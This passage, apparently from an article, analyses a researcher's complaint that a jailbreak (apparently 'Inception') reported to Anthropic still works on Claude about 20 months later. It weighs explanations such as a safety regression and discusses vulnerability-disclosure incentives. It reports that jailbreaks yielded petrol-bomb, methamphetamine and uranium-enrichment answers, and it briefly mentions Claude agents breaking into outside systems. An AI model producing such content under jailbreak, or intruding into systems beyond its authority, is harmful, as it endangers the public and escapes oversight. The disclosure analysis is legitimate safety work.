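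The site doesn't name the researcher, but the details suggest it was Dave Kuszmar. The CERT notice credits him with Inception, and iGuRu.gr links the complaint to an IEEE Spectrum article that AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) identifies as his. In that July article, Kuszmar described several weaknesses in nearly all the major models and urged companies to slow deployment and be more open.

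If the account is right, the same prompts still worked about 20 months after Anthropic first heard of them. Anthropic may never have fully repaired the weakness, or it may have closed the report because the answers were outside the subjects it protects most strongly. It may also have repaired the model it had in 2025 and then lost the protection in a later version. This last case would be a safety regression much like the iPhone flaw that Apple brought back, and it would be easy to catch because Anthropic already had the prompts.

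Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by running the prompts on each model released since March 2025. The researcher's test can't do that on its own, and it doesn't show how dangerous the answers were. According to iGuRu.gr, the jailbreaks in the wider study produced recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, as well as advice on enriching uranium. The recipes are easy to find elsewhere, but the uranium advice would matter much more if it were accurate and detailed. The researcher also connects the complaint to the incidents in which Claude agents broke into outside systems, but those involved no abusive user and provide little evidence about whether this jailbreak still works.

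Another finder makes a similar complaint. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* documents a report about a different alleged weakness and is subtitled "94 Days of Non-Response", although its own record includes two responses from Anthropic, which the finder evidently didn't consider real answers. These two complaints can't show how often reports go unanswered, because people who got a quick reply had no reason to write about it.

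Even a few such cases can affect later reports, because other finders read about them. A finder who expects no reply has more reason to post the jailbreak or go to a journalist or the government instead of reporting it privately. Would-be abusers can also learn from the December complaint that a publicly named and described technique may work on the current Claude, which they could check in a few minutes.
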